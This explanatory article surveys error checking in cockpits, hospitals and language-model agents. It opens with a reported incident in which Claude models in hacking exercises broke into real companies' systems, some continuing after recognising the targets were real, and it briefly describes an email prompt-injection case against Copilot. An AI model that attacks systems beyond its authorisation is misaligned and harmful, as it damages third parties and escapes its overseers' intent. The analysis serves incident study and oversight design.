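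The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a machine on a network and finds a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises. In six of the 141,006 runs in the review, the models gained access to real systems. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products to prevent misuse.

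All three models began with the false belief that the targets were not real. This was reasonable, because the belief came from the prompt and realistic targets are normal in such exercises. The models acted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real.

| Model | What it took its situation to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
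| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued, and did not return to the question |
| An internal research model (one run) | It took the machines for simulated ones until it saw that one belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if it were on the real internet. It then wrongly convinced itself that it was not. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged. When real security scanners later reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted characters.

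The date shows how one false belief can support another. Evidence $e$ should change the odds between a simulation and the real world according to

$$\frac{P(\text{sim} \mid e)}{P(\text{real} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{sim})}{P(e \mid \text{real})} \times \frac{P(\text{sim})}{P(\text{real})}$$

A real computer in 2026 shows a date in 2026, so the date should hardly have changed the odds of a simulation. It is evidence of one only if the system believes the true date is earlier, perhaps because its training data ended earlier.

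A model that trusts its prompt may be right that it is probably in a simulation and still be wrong to continue. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, then sees something 20 times more likely in the real world. The odds fall to 99 to 20, so the probability of a simulation is still about 83%. But a one-in-six chance of attacking a real company is far too high. Anthropic makes the related point that Mythos 5 went to less than ideal lengths, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

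Opus 4.7, by contrast, had worked out that the system was real, so a better picture of its surroundings would not have been enough to stop it. It also needed to conclude that a real company was off limits, and in at least two runs it concluded the opposite. Good situation awareness doesn't guarantee good performance in people either.

Situation awareness is mostly independent of situational awareness in the AI-safety sense, but here the two almost coincided, because a model that wrongly thought it was in a test was also wrong about what it was connected to. These models did harm partly because they mistook the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better in it.

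Only the newest of the three, the research model, stopped, and it had already broken into a real system by then. Anthropic says the newest model stopping is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns against drawing strong conclusions because the three models faced different exercises and the comparison was not controlled.

### Sorting an incident into causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a way to sort the causes of such events. They look for system factors, such as training data or a flaw in the harness, and for contextual factors, such as unclear instructions or misleading information. Closest to the incident itself are what they call cognitive errors. They take the categories for these from human reliability analysis, the study of how people fail in work such as running a nuclear plant, and illustrate them with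 an agent that has to add payments to a web application:

| Category | What the agent fails to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Notice an input or give it enough attention | It overlooks an existing part of the code and plans to build it again |
| Understanding | See what the input means for the task | It doesn't realise that subscriptions require repeated billing |
| Decision-making | Weigh the options and choose well | It builds its own form for card details when a safer one is available |
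| Action execution | Carry out the chosen actions properly | It leaves out the code for handling errors |

Observation and understanding correspond to Endsley's perception and comprehension, but projection has no category of its own. Slips mostly belong under action execution. Ezell and colleagues stress that the categories describe flaws in what an agent does and don't assume that it thinks like a person.

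Under this scheme, the false statement in Anthropic's prompt and the open connection were contextual factors in all three incidents. Mythos 5 made an error of understanding. Opus 4.7's error fits better under decision-making, though the two runs in which it decided that the real company was part of the exercise could fit either category. Correcting the prompt or closing the connection might have prevented all three incidents, but teaching a model to recognise real systems would not have been enough for Opus 4.7.

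An outside investigator could not have made this distinction from the damage alone, because in both cases a Claude model broke into a company's systems and kept going. The evidence is in the models' written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in which the public has no such evidence. In 2025, researchers reported that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to identify the source of the instructions as an outsider, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have identified it correctly and complied anyway. Investigators should be careful even when they have a model's written reasoning, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

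The records also have to exist. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents do risky work such as handling people's money. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April 2026, and the company found it in late July, in test records that it still had. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. If a customer's agent did similar harm and nobody noticed for three months, the record of how the agent had interpreted its situation might already be gone.

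## Checklists, monitoring and cross-checks in cockpits and hospitals

Airlines and hospitals schedule checks while there is still time to correct an error, rather than relying on people to notice their own errors. Most of these are cross-checks, in which one person checks another's work. Incident reports leave out most of the errors that a checklist catches before takeoff, so cockpit observations and hospital trials are better evidence of how well the checks work.

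### How the checks work

An airliner has a flying pilot, who controls its path by hand or through the autopilot, and a monitoring pilot, who watches the instruments, the aircraft's position and the flying pilot's actions. The captain and first officer usually take turns in these roles, though the captain stays in command.

For most checklists, the pilots first set the controls from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order. The monitoring pilot then reads out each item on the list (the challenge), and the flying pilot looks at the control or display and states its condition (the response). The monitoring pilot should look too. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) gives an example in which the response to "landing gear" is "down, three green", because three green lights show that the wheels have locked in place. Degani and Wiener point out in *Cockpit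 Checklists* (1993) that the list backs up the pilots' memory and each pilot backs up the other.

With a do-list, the crew reads each item and carries it out before moving on to the next. Airlines use do-lists mostly for emergencies, when pilots may not remember steps they rarely perform. If an interruption makes the crew skip a line, no later check will reveal the omission.

A standard callout is a phrase that a pilot, usually the monitoring pilot, must say at a set point. "One thousand to go" means the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. On the approach to landing, "unstable" means something such as the speed or engine power is still outside its limits, and the crew should abandon the approach.

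In a read-back, a pilot repeats a controller's instruction while the controller listens for differences. If the controller says 8,000 feet and the pilot answers 3,000, the controller can correct the pilot before the aircraft descends too far. A read-back might not have caught the mistake of the captain in Alexander's reports who understood 8,000 but set 3,000, because the captain could have repeated the instruction correctly. It also can't reveal a controller's own error if the pilot repeats it faithfully. On one flight in Dismukes and Berman's study, a first officer caught such an error by listening to the ground controller's instructions to another aircraft, which would have sent it head-on towards theirs.

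Surgical teams hold a time-out just before the first incision, when everyone stops and the team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body. In a drug double-check, two nurses verify the details of the patient and the medicine before one of them gives it. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 94 of 97 respondents said their hospital required double-checks for injected chemotherapy, and 82 said so for intravenous drugs.

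| Check | Errors it mainly targets |
|---|---|
| Challenge-and-response checklist | Lapses, such as forgetting to extend the flaps, and slips in setting a control |
| Monitoring pilot | The flying pilot's slips, and changes in the aircraft's path that the flying pilot has missed |
| Standard callout | Failures of perception, when a busy pilot has lost track of height or speed |
| Read-back | Mistakes that begin with a misheard instruction |
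| Surgical time-out | Mistakes about the patient or the place to cut, and lapses such as a missed antibiotic |
| Drug double-check | Slips in choosing or measuring a drug, and errors in calculating the dose |

These checks compare what someone has done with a list, an instruction or a prescription, so they are much less useful when that standard is wrong. If a doctor has prescribed the wrong drug, two nurses can confirm that the drug matches the prescription and still give the patient the wrong one.

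### How crews lose the backup

To study how crews used checklists, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and searched databases of accidents and incidents. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying, and they took no notes during the flights. They were not trying to estimate how often things went wrong.

On several night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but did not turn on a light to read it. Other pilots touched the card but left it in its slot and went through the list from memory. Flying pilots often gave the right response as soon as they heard the challenge, without looking at the control, and some monitoring pilots never looked up from the card. When a list was long, crews tended to use it as a do-list, setting each item as they read it instead of first doing the set-up from memory,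 so they had no earlier work to verify.

Checklists should catch lapses, but completing one also takes memory. In one incident report, a crew in Denver reached the fuel item before anyone had fuelled the aircraft. They put the item off and finished the rest of the list. About ten minutes after takeoff, they noticed they had never gone back to it. A paper card can't show that an item is unfinished, which is one reason Degani and Wiener recommend placing the most critical items near the top, before an interruption is likely.

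In 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed just after taking off from Dallas–Fort Worth without its flaps extended. The cockpit recording contains the challenge "flaps", followed less than a second later by the correct response, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". Investigators thought so short a gap left little time for the actions the response required. The aircraft had an automatic warning for this error, but a faulty component prevented it from sounding.

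Accidents like this show that a checklist can fail, but not how often, because accident counts leave out the flights on which the checklist worked. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not lead them to notice.

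### What crews caught on ordinary flights

For the 2010 study, Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit observer's seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He recorded every departure from written procedure that he could see, however minor. He and Dismukes call these "deviations" instead of "errors" because some were sensible. For example, a pilot may be right to delay a callout to listen to a controller.

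Berman recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. Crews and others, such as controllers, corrected only 18%. The pilot responsible for the deviation made 17% of the corrections, and the other pilot made 63%.

| Deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **All primary procedures** (flying, navigating, communicating, setting up systems) | 314 | 35% |
| Autopilot settings on the main control panel | 18 | 78% |
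| Coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 76% |
| System settings | 62 | 52% |
| **All checklist deviations** | 194 | 14% |
| Failure to start a checklist | 13 | 77% |
| Checklist used as a do-list | 48 | 2% |
| **All monitoring deviations** | 391 | 6% |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 6% |
| Missing verification | 113 | 1% |

Crews were much better at catching errors in operating the aircraft than errors in checking it. A wrong autopilot setting can soon take the aircraft somewhere unexpected, and a controller who receives no answer will probably call again. But if a pilot fails to verify a setting that happens to be right, nothing unusual happens. Pilots can therefore get worse at checking without getting any feedback about it.

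Berman's 18% comes from a count that included very small deviations, and crews may have noticed some that they chose not to mention. Klinect and colleagues had reported in 1999 that crews on ordinary flights caught 36% of their errors, and Thomas and Petrilli found a rate of 63% in a simulator study. Only one observer could go on each of Berman's flights, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same events. The observer also had to use the direction of the pilots' heads to judge where they were looking.

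Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89% had no effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while 8.5% put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed. Pilots have many opportunities to deviate. For example, one airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities.

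### Looking without seeing, and not speaking up

Pilots nearly always find a switch in the position they expect, so they can see the expected setting even when the switch is set wrong. Many of the pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed had at some time looked at a wrong setting, seen it as right and given the standard response. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". A pilot who set the switch a minute earlier may also answer from memory, or confuse that memory with one from a previous flight the same day.

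Vague responses make it easier to answer a checklist item without checking it fully. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, imagine a captain who hears "Pressurization?", glances at the landing altitude selector and answers "Set", although the panel has another selector and six switches. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the value they see, such as "30.10" for an altimeter. They also suggest pointing at or touching each control. One first officer on Berman's flights did this, and it drew both pilots' attention to the switch.

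In 2005, maintenance staff apparently left the pressurization system of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on manual. The pilots did not notice while setting up the cockpit, during the checklist before engine start or during the checklist after takeoff. They mistook the cabin pressure warning for a different alarm and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people on board died.

A callout can also lose its value when a pilot waits for a prompt. Pilots missed the "one thousand to go" call or made it late roughly a third of the time, often because they spoke only after an automatic chime. If someone has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who relies on it won't make the call. Dismukes and Berman doubt that urging pilots to try harder would change much. They suggest that airlines might accept late calls and focus on preventing errors in the altitude setting.

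Noticing an error also doesn't help if the pilot says nothing. Captains pointed out 27.9% of first officers' deviations when the first officer was flying, while first officers pointed out only 12.1% of captains' deviations when the captain was flying. The observations don't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or mentioned fewer of those they noticed, but earlier simulator studies support the idea that deference plays a part. First officers in those studies were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain, and they tended to hint, whereas captains gave commands.

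The most common reason pilots of either rank gave for keeping quiet was that the error seemed minor. This is often reasonable, since constant objections make it harder to work together. But pilots also stayed quiet in more serious cases. Berman saw 11 unstable approaches, and in eight of them the crew continued past the point where the rules required them to abandon the approach if the aircraft was still unstable. All eight became stable before landing, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. Dismukes and Berman suggest that monitoring pilots should state the problem in numbers, such as "twenty knots fast". A busy flying pilot can act on a number at once, and a first officer may find it easier to say than a criticism.

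### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose that two people check the same work and each misses a share $p$ of the errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent ($\rho$ = 0), 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of errors get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. The second checker then catches 40% of the errors the first one missed, compared with 80% under independence. If the correlation is 1, the second checker catches none of them.

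Two checkers can have correlated misses without ever speaking to each other. Suppose that both always catch the obvious two-thirds of errors, while each misses 60% of the remaining third, or 20% of all errors. If their misses on the hard errors are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of that third, which is 12% of all errors. If their misses were independent across all errors, both would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Putting the checkers in separate rooms prevents them from influencing each other but does not make the hard errors easier to catch. A better remedy is to give the second person different evidence or a different method. The same problem arises when one language model checks another.

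A second checker can also make the first less careful. If a careful person working alone misses 20% of errors, two people who each miss 45% do no better together, because they still miss about 20% even when their misses are independent. When the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the benefit of a second checker disappears once each person misses 31%.

After the two Helios pilots first missed the wrong setting, they were probably more likely to miss it on the next two opportunities, because they were looking at the same panel, presumably with the same expectation that it was correct. If the three checks had been independent, each with a 1% miss rate, all three would fail on only one in a million flights with that wrong setting.

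### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the incision, and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the major complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

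In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
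| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Source of the data on complications | Trained staff who followed the patients | Administrative health records |

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of a checklist from the effects of other changes over the same months. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem, and the types of surgery stayed much the same. But the hospitals also learned about their own weaknesses before they introduced the checklist, and staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Results were similar whether or not a researcher was in the operating room, though staff could have known about the study either way.

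The figures for individual hospitals suggest that complications fell for more than one reason. In one hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, while surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better timing of antibiotics probably explains much of that drop. In another hospital, staff already completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and this share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might explain this, since the checklist also required introductions and a briefing, but so might extra attention during the study or some unrelated change.

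The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so design alone doesn't explain why its result differed. The two studies' results on deaths differ less than they seem to. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this fall was not statistically significant either. Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death fell by 9%, with a plausible range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so their data don't rule out a modest benefit.

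The results for complications are harder to reconcile. The complication rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the four richer hospitals but barely changed in Ontario. Administrative records miss some complications, which may partly explain Ontario's low rates, but the records should still have shown a fall of nearly a third unless recording had also changed.

A more likely explanation is the difference between having a checklist and using it. Suppose that proper use prevents a share $e$ of complications, and that adopting the checklist raises the share of operations with proper use by $u$. If those operations are otherwise typical, complications across the hospital fall by

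$$\text{Observed reduction} = u \times e$$

Haynes and colleagues found a 36% reduction in complications. The range Urbach and colleagues gave for complications makes a reduction of more than about 10% unlikely. If proper use of the checklist prevents 36% of complications, the two results are compatible only if proper use in Ontario rose by less than about 28 percentage points. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a completed form doesn't show that the team stopped and listened. Some hospitals were probably also doing much of what was on the list before they adopted it.

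Local leaders at the eight hospitals had volunteered to run the project, but staff carried out all six measured safety steps for only 56.7% of patients after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2% before.

### A randomised trial of crisis checklists

Randomisation can remove some of these doubts. In 2013, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published a trial in which 17 operating-room teams managed 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding or cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for a random half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the critical steps when working from memory and 6% with the checklists.

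The same teams worked under both conditions, so differences in skill can't easily explain the result. The trial is good evidence that a checklist helps trained people remember what to do in a rare emergency. But it measured whether teams carried out the steps, not whether real patients survived. The teams also knew the simulation was a test and had the right list at hand. In a real emergency, someone would first have to recognise which crisis it was and think to fetch the list.

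The crisis checklists also work more like do-lists than the WHO checklist does, supplying steps that people might not recall under pressure. The WHO checklist mostly covers routine steps that staff know well and can easily confirm without thinking about them.

### Double-checking drugs

Hospitals require two nurses to check many drugs, but researchers have not clearly established that this prevents errors. In a 2020 systematic review, Alain Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers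 do better than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the second check was independent.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 milligrams, can you check it?" The second nurse then expects to see 5 milligrams, so the two nurses are more likely to miss the same errors. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed double-check does not show which kind it was.

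Johanna Westbrook and colleagues measured this directly in a study published in 2021. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked them. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check when the rules required one | Doses |
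|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, plausible range 0.65 to 1.21). This result is mainly about primed checks, because only 36 checks were independent, far too few to reveal much. The range is also consistent with a moderate benefit from primed checks.

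The rules did not require a double-check for another 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of them. The double-checked doses had significantly lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses who ask for a check because something worries them may pay more attention to it than nurses following a rule. However, the nurses chose which doses to check, so those doses may have differed in other ways. For example, more careful nurses may have asked for more checks.

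Simulations show how a second check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs were still correctable when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not recognise it. In the other 15, they apparently did not check that step. A fuller checklist could help nurses who skip the relevant step, but nurses who look at the wrong dose and accept it need a more independent way of judging it.

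Staff may also complete only a small part of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses often skip the procedure because of interruptions or heavy workloads, because no second nurse is available, or because they see little risk.

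Lack of time makes these problems harder to fix. In the children's hospital, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital might prevent more errors if it required fewer double-checks and made each one independent. Westbrook and colleagues could not test this because they had only 36 independent checks to examine.

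## Tests of human-style checks in language-model agents

A designer can have an agent's work checked at every step or only at some, by a reviewer that sees the agent's reasoning or only its results. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue that there are far too many designs to try them all, and that models of human thinking are a good source of candidates. Several groups have built agents based on these models and measured the results. But a component named after a brain region can work quite differently from that region, so the best evidence comes from experiments that remove the component or replace it with something simpler.

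### Checking an action before it takes effect

When language models planned routes through a set of rooms, they often moved between rooms that were not connected. They could correctly identify the same paths as invalid when asked about them separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, concluded that models have many of the abilities needed for planning but don't reliably combine them. Their Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) makes a separate call to the model for each planning job. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

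All of MAP's modules are GPT-4 with different instructions and up to three examples. They work in a loop:

1. The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes some moves.
3. The Monitor checks the moves against the rules of the task. If a move breaks a rule, the Monitor explains why and the Actor tries again.
4. The Predictor works out where each permitted move would lead, and the Evaluator estimates how many more moves the goal would then take. The program looks a move or two ahead in this way and picks the most promising option.
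5. The Orchestrator decides whether the goal has been reached. If not, the loop returns to step 2.

MAP sends out only the finished plan, so the Monitor catches a bad move before it has any effect. This is action-based detection, which ReInBench's records of desktop agents could not show.

One test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs under strict rules. With three disks, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 alone and proposed no illegal moves. Without the Monitor, 31% of its moves were illegal. If those illegal moves were spread at random, only about 16% (0.69⁵) of five-move plans would be free of them. Removing the look-ahead or the intermediate goal reduced the number of problems solved by less than removing the Monitor did, and led to no illegal moves.

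Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex because of that region's role in conflict monitoring. But the Monitor compares a proposed move with written rules rather than measuring conflict between competing responses. This is closer to what people did in the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues when they noticed an error because it broke a rule. The experiment is good evidence for a separate rule check, but it provides little evidence about conflict theory.

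A legal move can still be a bad one. On PlanBench, a harder set of planning problems, a version of MAP without look-ahead solved 24% of the delivery problems, compared with 17% for the best alternative method, and 27.4% of the block-stacking puzzles with misleading names, compared with 10.6%. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer reasoning models may do some of the Monitor's work in their written reasoning.

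Ordinary code could enforce the rules of the Tower of Hanoi perfectly, so a language model is more useful as a monitor when the rules are in everyday language, like an airline's refund policy. τ-bench tests agents on rules of this kind by having them serve simulated customers. Before an agent changes a booking, the airline policy requires it to list the details and get a "yes" from the customer. This read-back lets the customer catch a wrong date. But every agent has to follow the policy, so the scores can't show how many errors the read-back prevents.

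Anthropic came closer to testing a checklist in 2025, when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool that only provides a place to write before the next action. Accompanying instructions told the model to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information it needed, and verify that its planned action complied with the policy. With both, the model completed more than half of τ-bench's airline tasks, up from about a third. The tool helped much less without the instructions.

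The effect is large, but the instructions also contained worked examples, so the list may not explain all of it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checks before irreversible actions. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign the same tasks to an agent with no check, one with a checklist and one that must read back its instructions, then count wrong bookings as well as completed tasks.

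### Deciding when to look more closely

Checking every step of an agent's work takes time. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two monitoring processes to deep-search agents, which answer hard questions through many rounds of web searches. The design follows research on human self-monitoring, in which a fast process detects that something is wrong and a slower one uses experience to work out what it is.

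The fast monitor can't simply raise an alarm whenever the agent is unsure, because an agent should be unsure when its sources disagree. It therefore compares the agent's uncertainty with the disagreement among the documents it has just found. A program sorts the documents into groups with similar content. If $p_i$ is the share in group $i$, the searching entropy is

$$SE_t = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

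This is 0 when all the documents are in one group and rises as they spread over more groups. The reasoning entropy, $RE_t$, applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for each next token and averages the result over the agent's reasoning at that step. From steps in past successful runs, the monitor learns how much reasoning entropy to expect for a given searching entropy. It then calculates the difference

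$$\epsilon_t = RE_t - (a \cdot SE_t + b)$$

and flags the step if $\epsilon_t$ is more than two standard deviations from zero in either direction.

Suppose $a$ = 0.2, $b$ = 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If five documents all agree, the searching entropy is 0 and the expected reasoning entropy is 0.3. An agent with a reasoning entropy of 0.6 is unusually unsure, so the monitor flags the step. If the five documents all differ, the searching entropy is 1.61 and the expected reasoning entropy is 0.62, so 0.6 is normal and an agent at 0.3 would be suspiciously confident.

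If the differences in successful runs follow a normal curve, the fast monitor will flag about 5% of ordinary steps, or two or three in a run of 50. Each flag triggers the slow monitor, a language model that receives the current step and lessons from four similar steps, two successful and two unsuccessful. If it finds an error, it adds a suggestion to the agent's context.

Sun and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary critic, a model that reviews every step without the entropy comparison or the lessons. The table shows average accuracy on four tests:

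| Agent's model | No monitor | Critic at every step | Fast and slow monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

Sun and colleagues also ran one of the tests, BrowseComp-Plus, with parts of the system removed. The Tongyi agent scored 51% without monitoring and 62% with the full system. Removing the searching entropy lowered the full system's score to 57%, and removing the lessons lowered it to 53%, so the lessons seem to matter most. The test used 100 questions, so the gap between 57% and 62% is five questions.

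The lessons complicate the comparison with human self-monitoring because GPT-5.2, a stronger model than any of the three agents, wrote them from 500 earlier runs. These ablations don't show how the agents would have done if they had simply received the same lessons at the start of each task, so some of the gain may come from good advice rather than from monitoring. The labels behind the lessons are also crude, because every step in a failed run counts as a failure, even if the step was sound. However, the lessons did carry over to different questions, as those from another test, GAIA, still raised the Tongyi agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus to 60%.

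### Watching somebody else work

The slow monitor can also look for errors in the records of other agents. Sun and colleagues tested this on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. The task is to find the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The lessons for each half of the collection came from the other half.

| Model | Right step found, automatically built teams | Right step found, hand-built team |
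|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with lessons | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 with lessons | 50.8% | 29.3% |

The lessons helped a great deal, but even GPT-5 picked the wrong step about half the time in the easier set. All the runs had failed, so the test can't measure how often the monitor would report an error in a run that had none.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *HelpMeOut*. They based their data on tests in which neuropsychologists watch people with brain injuries or dementia do everyday tasks, such as making toast and coffee, and record their errors. From these tests they created 20,000 simulated episodes, written as lists of actions. In one, a person making instant coffee never stirs it and uses a fork for the sugar. The observer sees the name of the task, the objects in the home and the actions so far. After each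 action it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred, and an estimate of 50% or more counts as an alarm.

Human annotators and 13 configurations of language models judged the same 60 episodes, half of which contained errors. These are the results for people and for the larger models with reasoning switched on:

| Observer | First alarm at the right step | No alarm | False alarms in correct episodes |
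|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 (low effort) | 46% | 15% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 8% | 77% |

In the remaining episodes with errors, the first alarm came too early or too late. The first two columns cover only 26 episodes and the last only 30, too few to compare the models reliably. The gap between people and Claude in false alarms is also small, with five episodes for people and nine for Claude. But all these models raised more false alarms than people did, although they were instructed to assume that a step was correct unless they had clear evidence otherwise. With reasoning switched off, most models rarely raised an alarm.

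People can do the steps of a task in different orders, so an observer can confirm that a step was skipped only when the person says the task is finished. The models did this poorly, with none scoring above 0.22 on a scale where guessing would score 0.07 and perfect detection 1. However, only four of the 60 episodes had a skipped step to confirm at that point, far too few for a firm conclusion.

A conventional program did better on the full set of 500 test episodes because it had a formal statement of the goal. When the person declared the task finished, the program checked whether the goal had been met, which revealed omissions without any false alarms. The program also compared the person's actions with its own plan during the task, but this raised alarms in 62% of correct episodes, because people often take a sensible route that isn't the shortest. An agent's harness could make a similar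 final check against a list of what the user asked for, but it should not treat every departure from a plan as an error.

The episodes are simulations, and two clinical experts found 10 of 12 sampled errors plausible. An observer of a real agent would often also have its written reasoning. This could make slips easier to spot by showing what the agent meant to do, but it could also persuade the observer to accept a mistake.

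### Learning to recover

Instead of running a separate monitor during every task, developers could train the agent to catch its own errors. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, already did this on two tests of tool use, BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench). GPT-5.6 Terra judged each step.

| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
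| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Wrong steps later put right | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Runs with errors in which all were put right | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The agents in ReInBench recovered from about half of their errors, but they used larger models, and Duan and colleagues counted whole errors instead of single steps.

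ReflectPO uses reinforcement learning to give a model practice in recovering from errors. The model attempts each task several times. The program then looks for points where two attempts diverged and led to different results, and for loops in which the model returned to the same situation. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong. The program restores a saved state from late in the faulty stretch, adds the hint and lets the model continue from there.

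If the original attempt earned a reward of $r$ and the new one earns $r'$, the training signal for the new actions is

$$A = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sigma},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $\sigma$ puts the signals on a common scale and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the hint turns a failure into a success, training makes the new actions more likely. If both attempts fail, the signal is zero. The program removes the hint from the text before this training, so that the model learns to recover without one.

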